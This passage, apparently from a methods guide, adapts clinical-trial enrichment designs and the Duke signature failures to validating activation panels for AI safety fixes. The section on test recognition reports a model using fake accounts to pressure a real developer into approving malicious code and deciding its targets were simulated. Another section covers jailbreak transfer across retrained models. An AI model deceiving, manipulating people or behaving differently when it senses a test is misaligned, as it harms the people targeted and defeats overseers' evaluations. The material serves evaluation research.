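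Some trials test the marker-positive group and the whole population instead. Polley and colleagues advise against this because a large benefit in the marker-positive group can make the overall result significant even if the marker-negative group gains nothing, and a developer might then apply the fix to every prompt.

Testing the whole population first can also hide a benefit. The IMpassion130 breast cancer trial tested overall survival in this order, and the result for the whole population was not significant. Under the trial's rules, the investigators then could not formally test survival in the marker-positive patients.

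The Marker Sequential Test is a compromise for a fix that may help everyone moderately. It tests the marker-positive group at a slightly stricter level, such as 2.2% instead of 2.5% in a one-sided test. If that test succeeds, it tests the marker-negative group at 2.5%. If it fails, it tests everyone together at the remaining 0.3%. Polley and colleagues estimate that this design needs about 4% more patients than the simple sequence.

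### The sample needed to detect an interaction

Showing that the fix works in both groups is easier than showing that it works better in one of them, which is the interaction that makes a marker predictive. Suppose half the units are marker-positive and the trial measures the overall effect with variance *V*. Each group has half the units, so the effect within each group has variance 2*V*. The variance of the difference between the two effects is

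2*V* + 2*V* = 4*V*.

When half the units are marker-positive, the difference in effect between marker-positive and marker-negative units has twice the standard error of the overall effect. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore takes four times as many units as detecting the overall effect itself, and detecting a difference half that size takes 16 times as many. If a share *m* of units is marker-positive, the variance of the difference is *V* / (*m*(1 − *m*)), where *V* is the variance of the estimated overall effect. This variance rises from 4*V* with equal groups to 5.3*V* when *m* is a quarter.

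A strong marker produces an interaction larger than the overall effect, so detecting it can take fewer units than the fourfold rule implies. If a perfect marker identifies the quarter of units that respond, and the fix has no effect on the rest, the difference between the groups is *d*₁ and the overall effect is *d*₁/4. Detecting the difference then takes 5.3/16, or about a third, of the units needed to detect the overall effect. If non-responders gain half as much as responders, it takes 8.3 times as many. A stratified trial of ordinary size can therefore find a marker that separates units that benefit from units that don't, but will often miss one that separates larger benefits from smaller ones.

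Running each prompt with and without the fix reduces *V*, often by a lot, but the difference between groups still has four times the variance of the average.

### Marker-guided against unguided treatment

A third design compares two policies. In the guided arm, marker-positive patients get the new treatment and marker-negative patients get the standard one. In the unguided arm, everyone gets the standard treatment, or the investigators assign treatments at random. The result is easy to misread, even though the comparison seems to show whether using the marker improves outcomes.

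Kunz, Jaki and Stallard (2018), in *An alternative method to analyse the biomarker‐strategy design*, show that the marker-guided arm can outperform the unguided arm even when the marker is useless. Suppose a fix lowers the failure rate on every prompt by 10 percentage points, and the "marker" is a coin toss. The guided arm applies the fix to half its prompts, so its failure rate falls by 5 points on average, while the rate in an unguided arm without the fix stays the same. A developer might credit the marker for a gain that came entirely from the fix.

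The remedy is to give the fix to the same share of units in both arms, choosing them by the marker in one arm and at random in the other. Any remaining difference then comes from the choice of units, but it is likely to be small. If a quarter of prompts improve by 20 points with the fix, the rest are unaffected, and the marker has 80% sensitivity and specificity, then 35% of prompts receive the fix in each arm. The average gain across all prompts is 4 points in the guided arm and 1.75 in the random arm, so the trial has to detect a difference of 2.25 points.

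A marker-guided trial also wastes units when both arms give them the same treatment. Kuan and Huang, in *Opportunities of enrichment designs in the era of precision medicine*, cite a lung cancer trial guided by the ERCC1 gene, in which about 57% of patients in the guided arm received the same drugs as the control arm. A marker-guided trial is justified when the policy of assigning fixes by marker needs testing, for instance because the marker is used to choose among several fixes or because users behave differently once a fix is in place. For a single marker and a single fix, a stratified trial is more informative.

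### Narrowing entry at an interim look

An adaptive enrichment trial starts with both marker-positive and marker-negative groups and pauses partway through to check the results. If the treatment seems to help only the marker-positive group, the trial then recruits only from that group. This design suits a marker that is plausible but unproven, because the trial itself provides some of the evidence for narrowing entry.

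As with false responders, the group that looks best at the pause may only have been lucky. Thall (2021), in *Adaptive Enrichment Designs in Clinical Trials*, illustrates this with ten random numbers between 0 and 1. Over repeated draws, each number averages 0.5, but the largest of the ten averages 0.91.

Burnett and Jennison (2020), in *Adaptive enrichment trials*, guard against false positives in two ways. First, they analyse the units recruited before and after the pause separately. Each stage gives a *z*-score, which is the measured effect divided by its standard error, and they combine the two as

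*z* = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂, where *w*₁² + *w*₂² = 1.

The investigators set the weights before the trial. If the fix has no effect, *z*₂ follows the standard bell curve whatever the first stage showed, because it comes from new units. The combined score therefore also follows that curve, and the decision at the pause can't inflate it.

Second, they use closed testing because they might claim a benefit in the marker-positive group or a benefit overall. To claim a benefit in the marker-positive group, they have to reject both the hypothesis that this group gains nothing on average and the joint hypothesis that neither this group nor the whole population does. To claim a benefit overall, they have to reject the joint hypothesis and the hypothesis that the whole population gains nothing on average. If the fix is useless everywhere, either claim requires rejecting the joint hypothesis, and they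 set the chance of that at 2.5%. If only one of the claims is false, making it requires rejecting a true hypothesis about that group or population, which also happens at most 2.5% of the time.

For the joint hypothesis, Burnett and Jennison calculate a first-stage *p*-value from those for the marker-positive group (*P*₁) and the whole population (*P*₃). They take the smaller of

- twice the lower of *P*₁ and *P*₃,
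- and the higher of *P*₁ and *P*₃.

Suppose the first stage gives *P*₁ = 0.067 (*z* = 1.5) and *P*₃ = 0.20, and the second stage tests only marker-positive units and gives *z* = 1.8. With equal weights of 0.71, the combined score for the marker-positive group is 2.33. The joint hypothesis has a first-stage *p*-value of 0.134 (*z* = 1.11) and a combined score of 2.06. Both combined scores exceed 1.96, the cutoff for a one-sided 2.5% test, so the developer can claim a benefit in the marker-positive group but can't make any claim about the other units.

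These safeguards work whatever rule the investigators use to decide whether to narrow entry. Burnett and Jennison find plausible cases in which the adaptive design beats both recruiting everyone throughout and recruiting only the marker-positive group from the start. But what investigators learn about the true effects at the pause adds only modestly to the design's value, because the early data are often too noisy to estimate those effects well.

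In medicine, outcomes may come too late to act on. Simon warns that a trial may have recruited most of its marker-negative patients by the time half of their expected events have occurred. A developer can score a model's answers soon after generating them, so an interim analysis is more useful in an AI trial than in a medical one.

### Finding and testing the marker in one trial

All the designs so far need a marker at the start. The adaptive signature design is for investigators who have many measurements and don't know which matter. *The Cross-Validated Adaptive Signature Design* (Freidlin, Jiang and Simon, 2010) describes the original version and an improved one.

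In the original design, the analyst first tests the treatment in all patients at a 4% significance level. If the result isn't significant, the analyst uses some of the patients, for example half, to develop a rule that predicts who benefits. The analyst then applies the rule to the remaining patients and tests the treatment at a 1% level in those the rule selects. Because the analyst develops and tests the rule on different patients, and the two significance levels add up to 5%, the overall risk of a false positive is at most 5%.

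Splitting the patients leaves few for either job. The improved version divides them into ten parts, develops a rule on nine and applies it to the tenth, then repeats this until it has classified everyone. No patient's own outcome influences that patient's classification. But every outcome influences the classification of other patients, so an ordinary significance test would be wrong. The analyst instead shuffles the labels that show who received which treatment and repeats the whole procedure, including the search for a rule. With *B* shuffles,

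*p* = (1 + number of shuffles with a result at least as strong as the real one) / (1 + *B*).

If searching through thousands of measurements tends to produce impressive subgroups by chance, it will produce them in the shuffled data too.

Freidlin and colleagues simulated trials with 400 patients and 10,000 genes, ten of which mattered. The drug helped only 10% of patients, and the response rate among the rest was 25%. The table gives each design's power, as a small range where two sets of simulations differed.

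| Response rate in sensitive patients on the drug | Test everyone at 5% | Original signature design | Cross-validated design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29–30% | 61% | 91% |
| 80% | 23–24% | 35% | 71% |
| 70% | 18% | 19% | 45% |
| 60% | 12–13% | 12% | 23% |

The advantage disappears when many patients benefit. With 40% of patients sensitive and a 60% response rate among them, all three designs had about 85% power. The method also can't reliably detect a weak effect in a small group, as the last row shows.

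Like gene measurements, activations number in the thousands and few may matter, so the design transfers easily. When a developer has run every prompt with and without the fix, they can shuffle the labels by reversing the sign of *d* for about half the prompts, chosen at random. But a significant result shows only that the fix works in the selected group, so the developer still has to test the interaction.

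### When the units are prompts

Leaving out patients who won't respond saves a medical trial a lot of time and money, since each patient may need years of treatment and follow-up. It also spares those patients side effects. Neither reason matters much for prompts in a laboratory test, where answers take little time and money to generate and nobody acts on them.

Suppose a fix lowers the failure rate from 40% to 20% on a quarter of prompts and does nothing for the rest, which also fail 40% of the time. The developer draws 20 answers per prompt with the fix and 20 without it. The average drop is 5 points. The noise in the measured responses has an average variance of 0.023, and the real differences between prompts add 0.0075. Because each prompt is its own control, the formula for the sample size becomes

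*N* = 3.24² × (variance of the measured responses) / (average drop)²,

which gives about 130 prompts, or 5,200 answers. With a perfect marker, the trial would need only about seven prompts. But generating and automatically grading 5,200 answers is a small job, and seven prompts would be a poor basis for any conclusion about how the fix behaves in use.

Developers should therefore usually run a paired, stratified trial, using every eligible prompt or a random sample from each band of panel scores. This design measures the average effect, the effect in each band and the interaction, and it reveals any prompts that the fix makes worse. If the panel doesn't exist yet, the developer can build it on one set of prompts and test it on another. The cross-validated signature design exists mainly because patients are scarce, but a developer can collect more prompts.

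A separate marker-guided trial would also add little. A developer who has both outcomes for every prompt can calculate how any policy would have performed, using the result with the fix where the policy applies it and the result without the fix elsewhere. Live conversations, which the developer can't replay, are again an exception.

Enrichment greatly reduces the number of answers a trial needs when failures are rare. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 answers and the fix halves that rate. A simple comparison needs about 63,000 answers per arm. If a risk score picks out a tenth of the prompts that account for 80% of the failures, the failure rate among them is 0.8%, and the trial needs about 7,800 answers per arm. This is about an eightfold reduction, compared with the 64-fold reduction the earlier formula would predict. The effect is eight times as large, but the variance also rises about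 eightfold because it is nearly proportional to the failure rate when failures are rare. Simon's formula includes a correction factor for this situation.

To find 7,800 such prompts, the developer has to screen about 78,000. Screening is still worthwhile if reading the activations for a prompt takes much less work than generating and grading an answer. The example uses prognostic enrichment, so it needs only a good forecast of failure. The result applies only to the selected tenth of prompts, and a fifth of the failures fall outside that tenth.

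The other exception is when grading is slow. If an expert needs ten minutes to judge each answer, the 5,200 answers in the first example take about 870 hours. A panel with 80% sensitivity and specificity would reduce the trial to about 27 prompts and 180 hours of grading. A developer could use some of the time saved to grade a random sample of marker-negative prompts and check whether the fix does harm on the prompts the panel excludes.

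### When each unit is a training run

Enrichment saves much more when the fix is training and the question is which models it will help. Each unit is then a model checkpoint. The developer makes two copies of it and gives one the safety training and the other the same amount of neutral training. The copies are not a perfect pair, because training runs vary by chance.

Suppose this chance variation gives the difference between copies a standard deviation of 15 points, and the training lowers the failure rate by 20 points in a quarter of checkpoints and has no effect in the rest. The noise is about the same as in the prompt example, so an unselected trial again needs about 130 pairs, which now means 260 training runs. A panel with 80% sensitivity and specificity would reduce the trial to about 28 pairs, or 56 runs, but the developer would have to screen about 80 checkpoints to find enough for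 the trial.

Few developers have 80 suitable checkpoints. A company that fine-tunes models for many customers might, but most of those checkpoints would come from one or two lineages, so the trial could provide little evidence about others. Testing the interaction is even harder. With equal numbers of marker-positive and marker-negative pairs, 90% power would require about 62 pairs of each, or nearly 250 runs.

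Even with so few units, an adaptive enrichment trial is a better choice than enrolling only marker-positive checkpoints, because no panel has yet predicted which models a safety fix will help. The developer could begin with 12 marker-positive and 12 marker-negative pairs, and drop the marker-negative group if its average improvement is below 5 points. In the example above, this rule would correctly drop the group about 77% of the time. If the fix instead improved every checkpoint by 11 points, the marker-positive average in the example, the rule would wrongly drop the group only about 7% of the time.

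After dropping the marker-negative group, the developer could add 20 marker-positive pairs, for a total of 44 pairs and 88 runs. Because the first stage enrols equal numbers from each group, its estimate for the whole population has to weight the groups by their true shares of that population. The 12 marker-negative pairs would measure the effect in their group only to within about 10 points either way. That is too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit, but it would probably reveal a fix that made those models much worse.

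## Validating a fixed panel on models and prompts it has not seen

Developers build a panel by trying many layers, measurements and cutoffs, and some of the choices they keep will suit only the units they tried. To find out how well the panel works elsewhere, they have to lock it, which means settling its measurements, weights and cutoff, and then test it on units that played no part in its development. Cancer researchers learned how much this matters from three trials at Duke University.

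### The Duke University trials

In 2006, Anil Potti and colleagues at Duke published a method for predicting which chemotherapy drugs would work for a patient. They compared the laboratory-grown cancer cell lines most sensitive to a drug with the most resistant ones, and picked the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups. A formula then combined the activity of those genes in a patient's tumour into one score. The team called this marker panel, which had dozens of measurements, a signature. By August 2009, 212 papers had cited the work.

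Researchers at the MD Anderson Cancer Center wanted to use the method, and two statisticians there tried to reproduce it first. The published descriptions were too vague to follow, so Baggerly and Coombes (2009), in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines*, worked backwards from the raw data and the published figures. Most of the errors they found were simple:

- For the drug doxorubicin, the Duke team reported 23 sensitive and 99 resistant patients. The data they cited had 94 sensitive and 28 resistant, which suggested that they had swapped the labels. A signature with swapped labels would recommend the drug to the patients least likely to benefit.
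- Only 84 of the 122 test samples for doxorubicin were distinct. One sample appeared four times, once as sensitive and three times as resistant.
- The gene list for cisplatin was one row out, so it named the neighbours of the right genes in the data table.
- The figure for temozolomide was a copy of the figure for cisplatin.

The team's software did not produce four of the entries on the cisplatin list. These entries were for DNA-repair genes, which the team had cited as a biological reason to trust the signature, and the study's arrays did not measure two of them. For the best-performing prediction in a later validation study, the published scores gave an AUC of 0.943. Baggerly and Coombes's closest reconstruction gave 0.348, which is worse than guessing.

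Similar mistakes are easy to make with activations. Some software counts the model's input embeddings as layer 0 and some starts counting at the layer after them, so "layer 20" can mean two different layers. An SAE feature labeled "harmful request" can also make a panel look trustworthy, as the DNA-repair genes did.

The statisticians first published their doubts in 2007. Two trials at Duke that used the signatures to choose chemotherapy for lung cancer patients opened that same year, and a breast cancer trial opened in April 2008. The three trials enrolled 127 patients in total. Duke suspended all three in October 2009, restarted them in February 2010 and suspended them again that July. None reopened, and the journals have since retracted the main papers.

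The fullest account is in the Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), which the US National Cancer Institute requested after the trials collapsed. It found that the Duke team had not locked the models before evaluating them. The team used different cutoffs for breast and ovarian tumours, and did not report in their papers whether the people calculating the scores knew the patients' outcomes.

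Some of the validation also used the wrong population. The team tested the cisplatin signature on ovarian cancer, then used it to choose treatment for lung cancer patients. They seem to have tested the pemetrexed signature only on 17 lung cancer cell lines, not on patients. In March 2008, Potti told the National Cancer Institute that it was "a little bit premature" to use the pemetrexed signature to sort patients, but a trial that did so had been open since October 2007.

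The National Cancer Institute had doubts about a lung cancer signature from the same group, so it insisted that another trial record the scores without using them to choose treatment. When the institute later obtained the data and code, it found the model unstable and could not reproduce the earlier validation. The error harmed patients far less because the scores had not guided anyone's treatment.

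### What the Institute of Medicine recommended

The Institute of Medicine made seven recommendations, three of them for the investigators who develop a test.

Before a test leaves the research laboratory, investigators should confirm it on independent samples, release the data and code, and define the test's intended use. Preferably, they should lock the calculation and apply it to those samples before seeing the outcomes. A certified clinical laboratory should then validate the measurement and the calculation. Investigators should not change the test during a trial without formally amending the protocol, and a substantial change may mean restarting the trial.

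The other four recommendations are for universities, funders, the FDA and journals. Universities should name an official to handle serious criticism and treat statisticians as equal partners in the research. Funders should pay for data release and support independent confirmation, which they had tended to avoid because it isn't original science. The FDA should clarify its rules for such tests, and journals should require trial registration and have a procedure for handling reported errors. The committee believed these measures would have prevented the problems at Duke.

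Most of this carries over to AI directly. The equivalent of the certified laboratory, though less obvious, is the software that will run the panel in production. That software may use lower numerical precision than the research code or format prompts differently, and either could change the activations. A developer therefore has to validate the panel in the production software, even if the weights are identical.

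### The procedure for a safety panel

Locking a safety panel means recording everything that affects its score: the model checkpoint, the prompt template, the layer and token position, the version of any SAE, the weights and the cutoff. The fix and the judge must be locked too, because a predictive marker forecasts the response to one specific fix. The developer can publish a cryptographic hash of the files, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters them.

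Rescaling is easy to overlook. In the Duke data, someone had standardised each gene separately in the training and test samples, so a patient's score depended on which other patients were in the batch. A locked panel has to give a prompt the same score whether the developer scores that prompt alone or with a thousand others.

The developer then registers the analysis by depositing a dated plan where they can't edit it. The plan defines failure and response, and specifies how many answers to draw and which scale to use for measuring the drop. It also sets a threshold for success, such as a gain at least ten percentage points larger in marker-positive prompts than in marker-negative ones. Without that threshold, the developer could call almost any positive result a success.

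A random split doesn't keep the test units separate if a collection contains paraphrases or hundreds of prompts built from one template, because near copies end up on both sides. Baggerly and Coombes found the repeated samples by correlating every pair and flagging correlations above 0.9999. A developer can correlate the activations for each pair of prompts in the same way, using a lower threshold to catch paraphrases, and then assign each cluster of similar prompts to one side of the split.

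Blinding is easier here than in medicine. The panel uses only the unmodified model, so the developer can calculate and deposit every score before running the fix on any test prompt. This prevents anyone from adjusting scores to fit the outcomes.

After that, the developer runs the test once. If they instead tried 20 unrelated versions of a useless panel on 50 responders and 50 non-responders and reported the best, its AUC would average about 0.61, even though no version had any real predictive power. A developer whose panel fails can revise it, but then needs new test units. New prompts are easy to find, but new models are hard to find, and each can serve as an untouched test only once.

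The report should cover discrimination, calibration and the gain in each marker group, because a panel can do well on one and badly on another. Discrimination is how well the scores rank units by response. Suppose a cutoff flags the top quarter of prompts in the original model, and every score is one standard deviation higher in a new model. The ranking hasn't changed, so the AUC is the same, but if the scores follow a bell curve, the cutoff now flags 63% of prompts. A similar shift may explain why a probe that Guan and colleagues meant to flag 5% of safe answers flagged 19%.

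The most important result for enrichment is the gain in each group. Suppose a locked panel flags 150 of 600 new prompts, and failures drop by 18 points in the flagged group and 7 points in the rest. If the measured responses have a standard deviation of 20 points within each group, the difference of 11 points has a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 15. The interval excludes zero, but the panel's internal measurements have added only 3 points if choosing the 150 prompts with the highest failure rates would have given an average drop of 15. The plan should therefore also name the competing forecasts, including the risk-only formula and a text classifier.

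### From new prompts to new developers

Even if the cisplatin signature's ovarian results had been sound, they would not have shown that it worked for lung cancer. A panel for AI fixes can likewise pass on one population and fail on another, so a validation result means little without a description of what was new about the test models and prompts. The table lists the tests roughly from easiest to hardest.

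| Held-out population | What is new | Nearest published result |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts | Prompts from the same collection, in the same model | Kortukov and colleagues' probes identified the likelier outcome 64% to 91% of the time |
| New failure types | Behaviours or topics absent from development | Fan and colleagues scored about 0.7 on unseen concepts, while Fomin and colleagues' probes gained nothing in five of six changes of subject |
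| New fine-tunes | Another checkpoint from the same lineage | Zhang and colleagues used activations from a pretrained ancestor to explain 27% to 48% of the variance in harm scores |
| New lineages | A model from a separate pretraining run | Li and colleagues' distance measure tracked the spread of harmful training in several model families |
| New developers | Another company's models, which its own staff test | None of the studies covered so far |

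The results for new prompts and new failure types come from tests on held-out data, but those tests did not measure the response to a safety fix. The results for new fine-tunes and new lineages are weaker evidence than they appear. Zhang and colleagues fitted their regression to the outcomes of the fine-tuned models it was meant to explain, so they did not test whether a finished panel transfers from one fine-tune to another. It may transfer poorly, because further training can make a probe less accurate. A marker could also fail when moved from one fine-tuned copy of a model to another, as Li and colleagues' steering direction did.

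Li and colleagues' distance measure comes closest to a panel that works across lineages. It has no weights to fit, so a developer could apply the same formula to any model. But they picked the layer after seeing the results. If they had fixed a rule in advance, such as "the layer two-thirds of the way through the model", and tested it on a new model family, they would have run a locked test, though for harmful training rather than safety fixes.

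None of these studies developed a panel for a safety fix on one set of models and then tested it unchanged on other models. The best-known results on steering and fine-tuning don't include such a test, though one may exist elsewhere in the literature.

Across model lineages, a developer can lock a rule for calculating a comparable number, such as a cosine similarity, but not a direction in the activations. Raw magnitudes are risky because they can differ widely between models. When Fan and colleagues steered three models with the weights of a trained probe, Llama 3.2 3B needed less than a twentieth of the strength the other two needed, so a cutoff on steering strength from one model would have been useless in another.

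When another developer tests the panel, the test also checks the work of the people who built it. Duke later surveyed 162 investigators involved in 40 papers that Potti had co-authored. A Duke official told the Institute of Medicine that about two-thirds of the papers would need partial or full retraction, yet none of the co-authors had called for a retraction before Duke contacted them. The errors came to light because outsiders wanted to use the method on their own data.

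### Duan's study of four models

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested one way of building a panel in four separately trained models. The aim was to predict how cleanly each of 300 SAE features per model would steer.

Duan measured stability and collateral spread. Stability is how consistently a feature pushes the model's next-token scores in the same direction in different contexts. Collateral spread is how many other features in a later layer the feature disturbs. When comparing groups of features, Duan divided this spread by the size of the steering effect. The predictors, which were available before any steering, included how crowded the feature's direction is, how often it is active, which other features are active with it, and how strongly it acts directly on the next-token scores.

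In each model, Duan fitted a regression to some of the features and predicted the results for the rest. The table shows how much the regression improved the rank correlation over a forecast from the feature's frequency alone, averaged over eight measures of stability and side effects. For the last column, Duan ranked features that the regression had not used, then steered with the 25 to 32 best and the 25 to 32 worst on fresh text.

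| Model | Gain in rank correlation | Strongest single predictor | Benefit of choosing features in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.39 | Crowding | More stability and less collateral spread |
| Pythia 70M | 0.42 | Direct effect on next-token scores | More stability only |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.19 | Length of the feature's encoder vector | Slightly less collateral spread only |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | Direct effect on next-token scores | Less collateral spread only |

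The method worked to some degree in all four models, but the best predictor and the kind of benefit differed between them. In Llama, the chosen features disturbed about a quarter fewer other features for the same effect (0.209 against 0.281), with no significant gain in stability. In GPT-2, the gain in stability was clear, but the reduction in disturbance to other features was not significant after the strictest correction for multiple tests.

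Duan found transfer of the method between models, but not of the mechanism. To use the method on a new model, a developer has to steer with a sample of that model's features, record the results and fit a new regression. The panel can then help choose among the remaining features, but it can't predict whether the new model will respond before anyone has tried the fix on it, which a trial with models as units would require.

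Changing the SAE can change a panel's results. Duan kept the model and texts the same but replaced Llama's SAE with one that had four times as many features. The forecasts stayed useful, but the benefit of choosing features in advance became less reliable and appeared for stability instead of collateral spread. A developer who updates an SAE has changed the panel and needs to validate it again.

Khan and colleagues left the side effects of crowded features for later work. In GPT-2, steering crowded features disturbed more of the other features (rank correlation 0.47), so choosing features that need only a low dose could mean choosing those with the widest side effects. Crowding was not the strongest predictor of side effects in the other models, and Duan steered on Wikipedia text at a single main strength, so the trade-off needs testing on safety behaviours.

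### How much a few models can prove

A developer who tests a panel on five models with 1,000 prompts each has 5,000 responses, but they are not 5,000 independent pieces of evidence about models in general. Some models respond to a fix more than others, so two responses from the same model tend to be alike. If the correlation between them is ρ, and the developer uses *k* models with *m* prompts each,

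effective observations = *km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.2, the denominator is 1 + 999 × 0.2 = 200.8, so 5,000 responses carry about as much information as 25 independent ones. The table shows that adding prompts soon stops helping.

| Models | Prompts per model | Total responses | Effective observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 18 |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 24 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 25 |
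| 20 | 250 | 5,000 | 98 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 240 |

Suppose the responses have a standard deviation of 25 points. An analyst who ignored the clustering would report the average response to within 0.7 points. The correct standard error is about 5 points, and because it is estimated from only five models, the 95% confidence interval is about ±14 points. If three of the five models share a lineage, the uncertainty is probably even larger.

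Comparing marker-positive with marker-negative prompts within each model avoids part of this problem, because the model's average response cancels out. But the difference between the two groups of prompts can also vary from model to model, as the benefits did in Duan's study, and five models then provide only five measurements of it.

The numbers are also sobering when the panel makes one prediction per model. Suppose it predicts whether a fix will help each of 12 new models and is right every time. If its true accuracy were *a*, the chance of 12 correct predictions would be *a*¹². That chance falls to 5% when

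*a* = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78,

so a perfect record supports a one-sided 95% lower bound of only 78%. One mistake would reduce the bound to 66%. To support a bound of 90%, the panel would need 29 correct predictions out of 29.

How much a perfect record shows also depends on the mix of outcomes. If the fix helps 80% of all models, always predicting that it will help has a 7% chance of being right for all 12, so a perfect record would show very little. If only six of the 12 models respond, coin tosses would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of matching every outcome. A developer should therefore try to include models for which the panel predicts the fix will fail. These calculations treat the models as independent, so results from 12 fine-tunes of one base model would show much less.

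### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a tumour, a language model can behave differently because it is in a trial, and the newest models often raise the possibility that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

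A panel could pass every step of the procedure even if the fix would do almost nothing in ordinary use. For example, a fix might lower the failure rate from 30% to 5% when the model recognises a test and have no effect otherwise. If some test prompts look artificial and others look real, a panel that only detects artificial prompts would rank the responses well and be well calibrated, and would pass again on new prompts from the same collection. But few prompts in ordinary use look like tests, so the fix would rarely lower the failure rate there.

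Recognising the test can also distort the results when the fix is genuine. Suppose a fix halves a failure rate of 40% in ordinary use, a drop of 20 points. If recognising the test also halves the failure rate, with or without the fix, the trial will show a drop of only 10 points, from 20% to 10%. The panel might still rank the prompts correctly, but it would forecast drops half as large as those in ordinary use. Running each prompt with and without the fix doesn't remove this error, because recognition affects both runs.

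It is difficult to estimate how much evaluation awareness changes a model's behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, in which a judge model scored each transcript using readings of the model's internal state. The judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. This is a stricter measure than AISI's, which counts cases where the model only considered that it might be in a test. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Validating a panel requires separate estimates of this effect for the model with and without the fix.

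A dispute from October 2026 shows how hard it is to tell whether a model behaves better because its training improved or because it noticed the test. During a cybersecurity evaluation by AISI in July, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better in later tests, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If two expert teams can't settle that question for one well-studied incident, a drop in failures on ordinary test prompts is weak evidence by itself that a fix worked.

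A panel trial should still count a failure in its outcome when the model wrote that the situation was simulated, and should also record that the model wrote this. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in replications of the incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

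The developer can then check whether the panel still predicts response among prompts with the same level of recognition. This check requires enough prompts that the model doesn't treat as tests. If the 96% rate applied to a trial of 1,000 prompts, only 40 such prompts would be left. With 20 in each marker group and a standard deviation of 20 points, the trial could measure the difference in response only to within about 12 points either way. Real user requests, run with the same tools and system prompt as in the live product, are a better source. The developer should hold these out as a separate population and report their results separately, since a panel that works on artificial prompts but fails on real ones may be detecting that the model is being tested.

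## Whether the same prompts fail after retraining

A panel built on one model will select the wrong prompts for the next model if retraining changes which prompts fail. How much the set of failing prompts changes depends mainly on which stage of training the developer repeats.

### Jailbreaks in 150 related models

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. A jailbreak is a prompt that wraps a harmful request in text designed to get past a model's training to refuse. For each of 25 data recipes, which are bodies of pretraining text with their own sources and filtering, they took three one-billion-parameter models that differed only in their pretraining seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the text. They then gave each of these 75 models the same post-training, which teaches a model to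 follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They did this twice per model, with the training examples in a different order each time, to produce 150 models.

Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. A judge model identified the refusals, and every other answer counted as a failure. Chang and colleagues then correlated the per-prompt failure rates of pairs of models, correcting for sampling noise so that two identical models would score about 1.

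| What the two models share | Correlation of failure rates | Chance that a prompt that nearly always breaks one model also nearly always breaks the other | Leads of 10 to 20 points between jailbreak templates that reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| The data recipe only | 0.811 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

Repeating the post-training hardly changed the set of prompts that failed. Repeating the pretraining on the same data changed it noticeably, and also switching to different data made little further difference. These three changes ranked in the same order in all 25 recipes, and the gap between the first two also appeared in models with 150 million and 300 million parameters.

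Attack rankings from a single model may not hold after retraining. Part of the prompt set combined harmful requests with 91 jailbreak templates. The template that worked best on one model remained the best in 67% of pairs after new post-training, but in only 27% after new pretraining. Even the 67% figure reflects some noise, since each template had only 5 to 24 prompts.

Still, 0.811 is a high correlation. When Chang and colleagues took the tenth of prompts that broke one model most often, a model from another run on the same data failed on them 93% as often as the first model did, so a developer who reused those prompts would still have a list of dangerous ones. Much of this agreement comes from some templates being strong, and some requests being easy to extract answers to, whatever the model. After Chang and colleagues subtracted those two effects, the gap between pairs that shared a pretraining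 run and pairs that shared only a recipe grew from 0.21 to 0.53. An activation panel is supposed to find the failures that a list of templates and topics would miss, and those failures carry over worst to a new pretraining run.

Reusing the seed doesn't help much in reproducing the same failures. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more from its original seed, and after post-training the copies correlated at 0.844, compared with 0.814 for runs with different seeds on the same data. Small differences in the order of GPU arithmetic can make two runs diverge. In a shorter test, the weights differed after the first training step. A developer who wants to reproduce the same failures therefore needs the saved checkpoint, not just the recipe and seed.

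### How often a model fails

The data recipe matters more for a model's overall failure rate. Chang and colleagues attributed 49% of the variation in that rate across models to the recipe, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed. The intervals are wide (12% to 70% for the recipe and 16% to 59% for the run), so the ranking of the first two is uncertain.

This doesn't contradict the correlations, because correlation doesn't depend on the models' average failure rates. Suppose model A fails on three prompts 10%, 30% and 50% of the time. Model B, with rates of 20%, 40% and 60%, correlates perfectly with A but fails more often. Model C, with rates of 50%, 30% and 10%, fails as often as A on average, but it fails most on the prompt where A fails least.

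Averaging probably explains why the recipe's effect is clearer in the overall rate. If a new pretraining run makes some prompts more dangerous and others less so, most of those changes cancel over 3,212 prompts. If the changes were independent and had a standard deviation of 15 points, the overall rate would typically move by only about 0.3 points. A recipe that makes a model slightly more willing to answer everything would move the overall rate by the full amount. The changes can't be fully independent, because the run accounts for 32% of the variation, and prompts built on the same template are likely to move together.

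A forecast of the overall failure rate might therefore remain more accurate than a ranking of prompts after a new pretraining run on similar data. But a single model gives a poor estimate even of the overall rate. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, the order contradicted the recipes' six-model averages 23.4% of the time.

### Larger models and failures other than refusal

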